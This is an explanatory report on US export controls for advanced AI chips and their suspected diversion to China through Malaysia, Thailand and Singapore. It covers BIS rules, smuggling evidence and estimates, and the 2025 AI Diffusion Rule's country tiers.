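# Transshipment rules for Malaysia, Thailand and other third countries in US AI chip export policy

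## How AI chips reach a third country and how US law follows them

AI chips are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful of them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a US Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces that requirement. The requirement is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. US officials suspect that some chips still reach China through third countries, including Malaysia and Thailand.

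The newest response is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. Among other things, it requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS had considered public comments and may still change. The rule covers the same chips as older rules but uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the term.

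### One server, several countries

Much of the hardware never touches US soil. The following example is invented, though each step in it is of an ordinary kind.

A company in California designs a chip and sends the design to a foundry in Taiwan, which builds the circuits on silicon wafers. A packaging firm cuts up the wafers, mounts each processor beside its memory and tests the result. A Taiwanese manufacturer then puts eight of the finished chips into a server. The buyer of record is a distributor in Singapore, so the invoice goes to a Singapore address. But the distributor has already resold the server to a data centre operator in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, and asks the manufacturer to ship it there. The crate flies from Taipei to Bangkok, where a freight forwarder moves it to a second aircraft, and it ends up at the data centre in Johor. The operator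 rents out computing time on the server to a customer who could be anywhere.

A server might be billed to an address in Singapore, shipped through Thailand and used in Malaysia. An official in Singapore would find a record of the sale but no server. Thai customs would have the crate for a few hours, with no Thai buyer. Malaysian customs would see the server arrive, perhaps with papers listing a Singaporean seller and a Taiwanese shipper. The customer who uses the computing power may not appear in any of these records.

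US law has a term for each of these movements. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (EAR) defines an export of goods as a shipment out of the United States. The Johor server was not exported under this definition because it shipped from Taiwan, though the design file that left California is a separate question. The server's trip from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, which is a shipment of an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another. The change of aircraft in Bangkok is transshipment, which means moving goods through an intermediate country on the way to another. If the crate had stayed on the same aircraft, the usual term would be transit.

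Under the EAR, an item that passes through one country on its way to another counts as a reexport to the country where it is going. Transit or transshipment through Thailand therefore does not make Thailand the destination. Similarly, if a broker declares Johor as the destination but plans to send the server on to Shenzhen, the shipment is legally a reexport to China. False papers do not change the legal destination, but they make it much harder to prove.

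If the server instead stays in Johor and the operator sells it to the company next door, the sale is an in-country transfer, meaning a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. An operator that keeps the server but puts it to a different use also makes an in-country transfer. The server doesn't cross a border in either case, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

Diversion means sending controlled goods to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid or that the licence did not cover. A reexport can be a diversion, and so can a transfer between two rooms of the same building. Transshipment through a port is not diversion in itself.

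### Why the EAR apply to a sale between two foreign companies

A Taiwanese manufacturer sold to a Singaporean distributor, which sold to a Malaysian operator. The US claims jurisdiction over both sales because of the item sold, regardless of the parties' nationalities.

The EAR cover everything located in the United States, including goods in transit, and all US-origin items anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made goods if controlled US parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent if the goods are going to a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran. For some items, any amount of controlled US content is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR also cover certain foreign-made items that contain no US parts but depend on US technology. An AI chip from a Taiwanese foundry typically falls under this rule.

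The version of the rule for AI chips has a product condition and a destination condition. To meet the product condition, an item must be a listed kind of chip or computer. It must also be either the "direct product" of specified technology or software subject to the EAR, or made in a plant that is such a product or has an essential piece of equipment that is. Testing equipment counts as essential. So one US-designed tool on a production line in Taiwan can be enough to bring the chips from that line under US regulation.

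BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule aimed at foundries and packaging firms, states that it is extremely challenging to make a chip that exceeds the US performance limits without US technology, software and tools. If that is right, the product condition in practice covers nearly every chip that anyone would want to smuggle.

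The chip rule's destination condition has widened since November 2024. The text of BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* from that month covered items bound for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with some allies excepted. These are US lists of countries that raise national security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, and D:5, the arms-embargo list, includes China. The rule also covered items bound anywhere in the world for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. By August 2026 the condition read "any location worldwide". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope while removing most of an unenforced January 2025 scheme for worldwide licensing.

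An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and BIS warns readers not to confuse the two. For example, a server going to an ordinary German company for its own use is subject to the EAR but would normally need no licence. Because the regulations apply worldwide, they still cover the server if the company resells it to somebody in Malaysia.

Lawyers disagree about whether the United States should apply its law abroad in this way. Teter (2026) argued in *Out of Control* that the expanding foreign direct product rule is in growing tension with both international and domestic law. Teter also argued that companies are unlikely to challenge the rule and unlikely to win if they do, and found its further expansion more troubling for that reason.

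The EAR also do not displace the law of the country where the server stands. A firm in Johor has to obey both Malaysian law and the EAR, and complying with one is no defence under the other. The regulations permit BIS to investigate and to check shipments abroad, but its officials must act with due care in a foreign jurisdiction and, as far as possible, consistently with the host government's laws. The US therefore claims much more authority over a server in Johor than its officials can exercise on site. BIS has other leverage over foreign firms. For instance, it can put a firm on the Entity List, a list of parties to whom sellers may not ship specified items without a licence.

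### Licences, knowledge and red flags

A licence is BIS's permission for an export, a reexport or another regulated activity. When a rule requires a licence, the seller must either apply for one or qualify for a licence exception, which lets anyone who meets its conditions ship without applying. When no rule requires a licence, the exporter enters NLR, for "no license required", in the electronic filing that accompanies a US export.

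Whether a sale that requires a licence can go ahead depends on the review policy, the standard officials use to decide applications. BIS (2023) adopted a presumption of approval for many of the destinations covered by its chip rule that year, and a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries. The presumption of approval did not apply to buyers whose headquarters or parent company was in Macau or a D:5 country.

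BIS can also change how it reviews licence applications without changing which exports need a licence. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched applications to export the Nvidia H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers still need a licence, but their odds of getting one have changed.

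Many of the rules apply only when someone has "knowledge" of a fact, such as where a chip will end up. The legal definition, as quoted in BIS (2004), is broader than the ordinary one and covers both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is or will be true. BIS infers that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A distributor who deliberately avoids asking who owns a new customer would therefore have a weak claim to ignorance. A separate general prohibition forbids proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

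In daily business, sellers apply this standard by watching for red flags, which are circumstances that ought to make them suspicious. BIS publishes a list of them. Under Red Flag 19, for example, if a customer orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory packaged next to the processor), the foundry should assume that the chip is highly likely to need a licence, whatever the customer claims about its performance. The foundry then has to investigate and ask about the end use, the end user and the country of final destination. If the answers do not resolve the red flag, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

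In its January 2025 rule, BIS found this flag inadequate because chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can also exceed the performance limits, and a foundry with an order below that number had no guidance. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and hire a packaging firm to build it into a product well over the limits. Contracts might forbid the foundry to examine the design file, and performance is hard to judge even with the file.

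The weakness of knowledge rules extends beyond chip design. They are good at punishing sellers who ignore warning signs, but less good at stopping a buyer who has prepared a plausible company, a real address and a signed statement of end use. A distributor who asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies has arguably met the standard, even though the server still goes to China.

### Which chips count

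The US Commerce Control List gives each kind of controlled item a code called an Export Control Classification Number. The two codes that matter most for AI are 3A090, which covers the chips themselves, and 4A090, which covers computers, assemblies and components that contain them. Within 3A090, paragraph .a covers the most capable processors, .b covers a less capable tier, and .c covers high-bandwidth memory.

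A server may also belong under another code because of a feature such as encryption. To keep such machines under the controls, BIS added ".z" paragraphs to nine other codes in 2023. A machine classified under 5A992.z, an encryption code, counts as an AI item for these purposes, as does one under 4A090.

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

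MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition count as two operations. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. Manufacturers' data sheets generally count the two operations separately, so their figures already include the 2.

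Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at half the speed, roughly 990 trillion operations a second, and 990 × 16 gives nearly the same TPP. The measure is weighted by bit length so that a designer cannot lower the score by quoting the speed at a different precision.

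Paragraph 3A090.a, as BIS wrote it in 2023, covers data centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the January 2026 policy on China allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 meets the TPP limit.

### Destination, headquarters and end use

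A listed chip needs a licence only when a further condition is met. US chip rules have used three such conditions, and the Johor server can meet any of them.

A destination rule requires a licence based on the country where the goods are going. It is the simplest kind of rule to apply, since the order form usually shows the destination. It is also crude, because a Malaysian university needs the same licence as a shell company, and a smuggler can respond by choosing a country that is not on the list. Before 19 November 2026, BIS was not enforcing a destination requirement for Malaysia, so a sale to an ordinary Malaysian operator in Johor did not need a licence on the basis of destination. The same sale now needs one.

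The headquarters test depends on who the buyer is. If the Johor operator is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the sale has needed a licence since 17 November 2023, and would need one even if the data centre were in Norway. Some exporters began to doubt this after BIS moved the requirement into the January 2025 licensing scheme and then declined to enforce that scheme. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the test had applied throughout.

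This control is more precise than a list of countries, but it requires the seller to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, and a front company with local shareholders may pass the check. It also doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents time on someone else's chips instead of buying its own. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that gap to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed the position in 2014. Until November 2026, a data centre in Johor could therefore lawfully buy AI chips and rent time on them to a customer in China, even though shipping the same chips to that customer would have required a licence.

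End-use rules depend on what the chips will do. A rule that BIS added in November 2026 requires a licence when a party knows that chips are going into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also applies when the use changes after delivery, even if whoever holds the chips by then had no part in the original sale. Of the three types of control, this one comes closest to addressing US officials' concern about Chinese companies' access to computing power. Compliance is also the hardest to observe from outside, because an operator can change customers without moving the chips.

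A rule can depend on both the chips' destination and the buyer's headquarters. BIS exempts US-headquartered companies, and subsidiaries with a US parent, from the new five-country licence requirement if the seller files certain reports. A US cloud company can therefore bring servers into Johor without the licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. But if the seller knows that the US company will rent those servers to Chinese customers above the threshold, the end-use rule applies and the sale needs a licence.

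## Controls on China and the evidence of diversion, 2022 to 2024

BIS released its first AI chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. The rule covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, some chipmaking equipment and goods bound for supercomputers in China. BIS (2022) gave weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses as its reasons. The rule introduced the codes 3A090 and 4A090, which took effect on 21 October (DLA Piper, 2022). From then on, sellers needed a licence to export or reexport the listed chips to China, or to transfer them within it (Squire Patton Boggs, 2022). The rule therefore covered a server that a Malaysian buyer sent on to Shenzhen, but the buyer could order the server without a licence, and BIS had no routine way to learn that it was later sent to China.

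The 2022 rule also left Chinese buyers a lawful substitute. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it was both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. This reduced performance by only 10 to 30 per cent, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Because they could buy such good chips legally, most Chinese companies had little reason to pay a smuggler.

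### The October 2023 rule and the countries it left out

A second BIS rule, in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the link-speed condition and relied mainly on TPP, so the substitute chips, the A800 and H800, now needed licences too. BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to all countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 22 arms-embargoed countries in D:5. The same rule introduced the headquarters test.

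Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia were in none of the three groups. Vietnam was in D:1, so the requirement applied to it. BIS had reused lists drawn up for other purposes, and countries are not put on them for having a busy port or a growing data centre industry. BIS also had a commercial reason to keep the controls narrow. One commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about unilateral controls and meant to keep its own as focused as possible.

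An H100 that BIS would normally refuse to license for Shenzhen could therefore still go to an ordinary buyer in Johor without a licence. This difference in the rules was worth a lot of money. Grunewald and Fist estimated in 2025 that the best banned chip was about seven times as fast at training AI models as the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese chip. A shell company cost a few thousand dollars and took hours or days to set up.

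Grunewald and Fist describe one such purchase, citing reporting by The Information, a US technology news outlet. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company create a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, so the seller saw only a Malaysian customer with a Malaysian address. He also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips then went to China.

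The policy analyst Gregory Allen said in written testimony to the US House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. The timing fits the stronger incentive to smuggle after the controls tightened, although journalists may also have begun to look harder then.

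### Imports into Malaysia and Thailand

Much of the suspicion about Malaysia started with customs data. Taiwan, where manufacturers build many AI servers, exported $3.4 million worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to government figures reported by Tom's Hardware. *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), by the market research firm TrendForce, gives $2.40 billion for March 2025, probably because the two counts include different products. TrendForce also relayed figures showing that Malaysia imported $4.88 billion worth of graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI, in all of 2024 and $6.45 billion worth in the first four months of 2025.

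Notebookcheck compared the imports from February to April 2025, worth about $5.33 billion, with Nvidia's sales of about $43 billion for the quarter. If nearly all the hardware was Nvidia's, about an eighth of the company's sales by value went to a country of about 35 million people.

A great deal of hardware clearly arrived, but it may not all have stayed, and there are several lawful reasons for such a jump. One is that processors are shipped to Malaysian plants for assembly into servers and then leave again, quite possibly for data centres in the United States. TrendForce (2025) reported that Wiwynn, a Taiwanese server manufacturer, began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. Super Micro, an American server maker, was shipping from new capacity in Johor by the end of 2024, producing up to 5,000 racks a month. Foreign technology companies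 were also building data centres in Malaysia. In early 2025, every buyer had a reason to hurry, because the US worldwide licensing scheme announced that January was due to take effect in May.

Chinese customers may also account for some of the demand by using chips that stay in Malaysia. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia-equipped servers there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June that it was verifying the report and checking for breaches of domestic law.

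Comparing two countries' records of the same goods gives better evidence of diversion than import totals, which cover only one side of the trade. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's study for the research group Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce such a gap. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs about a shipment's contents or destination, but much less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips.

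Lawful trade can produce a gap too. Importing countries generally record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. If a server is assembled in Johor, sold to a distributor in Hong Kong and resold in Shenzhen, China may record it as Malaysian without Malaysia recording it as an export to China. Some of those servers could also have contained the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China and could sell there without a licence until April 2025. The data support little more than the title's phrase, "consistent with" smuggling, but they are the strongest trade evidence that points to Malaysia in particular.

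Individual shipping records give more certainty about much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of an AI server. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount, and it must be, because Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, which a search of trade records for Nvidia products would miss. If some of the shipments through Vietnam came after November 2023, as seems likely, the licence requirement for exports to Vietnam did not by itself keep smugglers away.

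The trade figures for Thailand are less informative. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* appears to put Thai server imports in 2023 at $1.5 billion, slightly above Singapore's $1.3 billion. One year's total can't show a trend, and 2023 was before most of the alleged smuggling. Comparing the reported shipments with Thailand's data centre capacity is more useful. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers a Bangkok firm reportedly received in one US criminal case, worth about $2.5 billion, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of that capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A boom in data centres can explain a rise in imports, but the country can't run more servers than its data centres can power. The comparison still depends on the reported shipments, which the defendants may dispute.

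### Sales billed to Singapore

In its fiscal year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore. Grunewald and Fist describe these sales as exports to Singapore and note that the share rose sharply soon after the ban on the A800 and H800. They doubt that Southeast Asia needed so many chips, since only about 300 AI companies started there between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany and 388 in Japan. They conclude that a reasonable share of the chips was meant for China.

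This is the weakest part of their case, because a billing address doesn't show where the chips are delivered. Fortune reported in March 2025 that, according to Nvidia and Singapore's government, only 1 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. Multinational companies often run their purchasing from there and take delivery elsewhere. The number of AI companies is also a poor guide to chip demand, because one large cloud provider can buy more chips than hundreds of start-ups combined.

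The reply answers the charge that the chips stayed in Singapore, but doesn't explain where they went. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so customers in Singapore paid for more than $20 billion of goods that were delivered elsewhere. Much of it may have gone to American cloud companies' data centres. Some went to Malaysia, and in early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over $390 million of servers sent there. Outsiders can't work out how much went to each place, because Nvidia reports revenue by billing location.

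### Resale in China

Evidence from inside China, such as a banned chip in a Shenzhen dealer's stock, removes doubt about where the chip went. Whether it suggests a breach of the controls depends on the model. Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s before the October 2022 controls, so an A100 on sale in 2023 proves little. The H100 reached the market in volume only after those controls, so a genuine one in China is hard to explain without a breach.

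In 2024, several newspapers looked for sellers of restricted AI chips. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000, which the Times valued at $103 million. A start-up founder guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

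Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese sites themselves: the shopping platforms Taobao and JD.com, and Baidu Tieba, a discussion forum where people also trade. They found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single GPU cards. Some sellers on Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 GPUs for those with servers and 400 for those with cards. Applied to all the listings, the averages imply

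57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

or about 100,000 GPUs in December 2024. The authors call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several dealers may advertise the same stock. On the other hand, a buyer who wants thousands of chips would hardly look for them on a forum. The search is good evidence that a market existed and poor evidence of its size.

A high premium would suggest that smuggled chips were scarce, but the sources disagree about prices. Grunewald and Fist read the press reports as showing that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts resale prices at up to one and a half or two times the manufacturer's price. In its list of cases, the $103 million order contains chips worth about $50 million at source, and another deal went from $180 million to $230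 million, margins large enough to attract smugglers.

Dealers may also exaggerate. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, describes Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers. At least one of these companies says it obtained the chips from Malaysia. A reseller's claim about its supplier is little more than a lead for investigators until someone finds the shipment.

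### How many chips

Before the second rule took effect, CNAS published a forecast by Grunewald and Fist. They gave a 50 per cent chance that smugglers making a concerted effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and acknowledged that the analysis involved many subjective assessments (CNAS 2023). In 2025, with the press reports available, the two raised their median for 2024 to about 140,000 chips, eleven times the earlier figure, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

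They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and collects the results. CNAS's 2025 summary of the paper describes two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, place large orders directly with server makers, and divert part of what they buy. The simulation weighted the two routes by how likely the researchers thought each was.

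Epoch AI's ranges for the resale market, taken from the CNAS model, show why estimates of the market's size are so vague. There might have been anywhere from 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the two low ends gives about 7,800 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Reporters had established the number of vendors fairly well, but hardly anyone knew how many chips each one sold.

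Epoch AI used this method for one half of its own estimate. For the other half, it estimated the same quantity by listing the alleged diversions that have a chip count, discounting them for false or overstated claims, and scaling the result up for undiscovered cases. It counts in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power, because the newer chips in recent cases are much faster. The list comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The final estimate, a weighted blend of the two halves, is 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's computing power for AI and 3 per cent of the world's.

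The table shows medians from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The middle row is a projection by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

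The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model, and all three draw on the same few investigations. In Epoch AI's list, the five cases in which reporting covered both the diversion and the resale total only about 9,300 chips, so most of any estimate for 2024 is extrapolation.

The largest assumption on the diversion side is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's median is 25 per cent, so it counts each chip in a credible allegation as about four smuggled chips. It based that figure partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible. Nearly nine-tenths of the chips on its list of allegations come from two cases, the US prosecution over Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. According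 to Bloomberg, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in an audit. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the rest in further warehouses, but did not say how many were in each. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, Epoch AI's list shrinks by about two-fifths. Its median estimate of smuggled chips would fall by less, because Epoch AI's model already included that possibility.

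Other evidence suggests a higher number. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that one Megaspeed executive helped to arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That single network would account for half of Epoch AI's median chip count for 2024 and 2025. The report's source is two people who know her, and some of the chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought. As another rough comparison, the $3.2 billion trade gap between Malaysia and China would cover around 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's entry for the Super Micro case. That is a little over a fifth of the same median, which is a believable share for Malaysia.

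As a looser check, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the 3 per cent from smuggling gives about 8 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a separate estimate, based on customs records, that about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is in China. The first estimate counts what Chinese companies own and the second counts what is in the country, but a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands of chips is consistent with both. For 2024 alone, a figure in the tens of thousands is well supported, and one above 100,000 is more likely than not.

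For years Nvidia disputed that many of its chips were being diverted. It told reporters that its partners must "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions" and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted. By November 2026 the company was expanding its tracking of chips in Southeast Asia, and Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

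Malaysia's government took the suspicion more seriously from early on. According to Fortune, the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in March 2025 that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and he promised tighter rules. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Malaysia was working with both countries against smuggling. But it could not supply the missing numbers either. *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (CNA, 2026) reports that the minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 1 December that the authorities lacked proper records of who the country's chip customers were.

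## From worldwide licensing to a draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand, January to July 2025

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to any country, and would have given US officials a much clearer picture of who was buying AI chips in countries such as Malaysia, and how many. It took effect on 13 January, but sellers had until 15 May to comply, and the Trump administration dropped it on 13 May.

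BIS wanted to stop diversion and to limit where anyone could train the most advanced AI models. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and argued that a worldwide licence requirement would let it examine any risky sale. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips, and BIS thought that sending the models or the means to make them abroad raised the risk of theft. A senior White House official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Defense One (2025). The rule therefore included licences to stop diversion and limits on quantity to restrict where the models could be trained.

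### Three tiers of countries

Companies and ministers soon spoke of three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. BIS chose these partners because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. A company located and headquartered in Tier 1 could generally buy without a licence after signing a certification. Tier 3 was Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, where the presumption of denial remained.

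Every other country was in Tier 2, including Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025) pointed out that the tier also included close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

Each Tier 2 country had the same total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, regardless of size, so Singapore had as much as India. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the approved chips used up the allocation, and would then deny the rest. A government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these assurances as agreements to align export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States.

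Several kinds of sale did not count against the allocation. Small orders needed no licence. A trusted data centre operator could apply for "validated end user" status, which let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Operators headquartered in Tier 1 could seek universal status, which covered data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. Operators headquartered outside Tier 3 could seek national status, with a separate limit for each country where they built.

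There was also an exception for private companies that developed, produced or stored the chips, as long as they used them for nothing else and kept count of what entered and left each site. This would have mattered in Malaysia, where factories assemble servers for export.

### Buying chips for a data centre in Johor

Suppose that the operator in Johor is Malaysian-owned and wants servers with eight H100s each. At about 15,832 TPP a chip, one server comes to

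8 × 15,832 = 126,656 TPP

The table converts each limit in the rule into H100s.

| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | One buyer |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | All licensed buyers in Malaysia |
| Ordinary licence, after government assurances | 1.58 billion TPP, 2025 to 2027 | 100,000 | All licensed buyers in Malaysia |
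| National validated end user | 949.5 million TPP in mid-2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 60,000, rising to 320,000 | One company, in Malaysia |
| Universal validated end user | 7 per cent of the company's AI computing power | Depends on the company | One company, in Malaysia |

Under the small-order exception, the operator could buy 212 servers a year, but only directly from the exporter. The exception did not cover sales through distributors, so it would not have applied to the sale through a Singapore distributor in the earlier example. The operator would also have to certify that its total purchases from all sellers stayed within the limit.

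A larger order needed a licence, which put the operator in competition with other Malaysian buyers. If those buyers already had licences for 45,000 H100s, the operator could get about 5,000, and BIS would normally refuse the next applicant. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed described this as a race between importers in the same country.

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that a company's purchases counted against the limit shared by licensed buyers in its host country only until it became a national validated end user. By 2027, a single validated company could have had more than six times as much computing power as all the licensed buyers in Malaysia together. But several US agencies would first examine the applicant, including its ties to government and military bodies in China. It would also have to meet security requirements, including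 FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services.

Alternatively, the operator could rent its building to an American cloud company with universal status. Such a company could put up to 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country and up to 25 per cent in all of them combined. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could install 70,000 in Malaysia, more than the standard allocation for the whole country.

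The allocation was small compared with Malaysia's trade. At about $31,000 a chip, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.5 billion, while Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of Nvidia GPUs in April 2025 alone. Many of those would not have counted, because they were going to server factories or American cloud companies, but an independent Malaysian operator with large plans would have had good reason to worry. The limit would also have tightened as chips improved, because BIS set it in TPP and a chip with twice the performance would have used up twice as much of it.

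Smugglers could have avoided part of the rule by splitting their orders. The Chinese company that bought 2,400 H100s through a Malaysian shell company would have exceeded the small-order limit, since 2,400 × 15,832 is about 38 million TPP. Two shell companies buying 1,200 each would have stayed under it, and neither would have needed a licence. The seller would still have had to notify BIS of both shipments and pass on each buyer's certification, because the rule required notification of any small-order shipment above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). BIS would at least have had the names of two new Malaysian companies that it could check.

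### Objections from companies and governments

On the day the rule was released, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called it "sweeping overreach" in a company statement and said it would do nothing for US security. He complained that it would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs. The licence requirement did cover some gaming chips. But BIS also extended an existing exception, for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, to every country outside Tier 3, so the rule would have affected few gamers.

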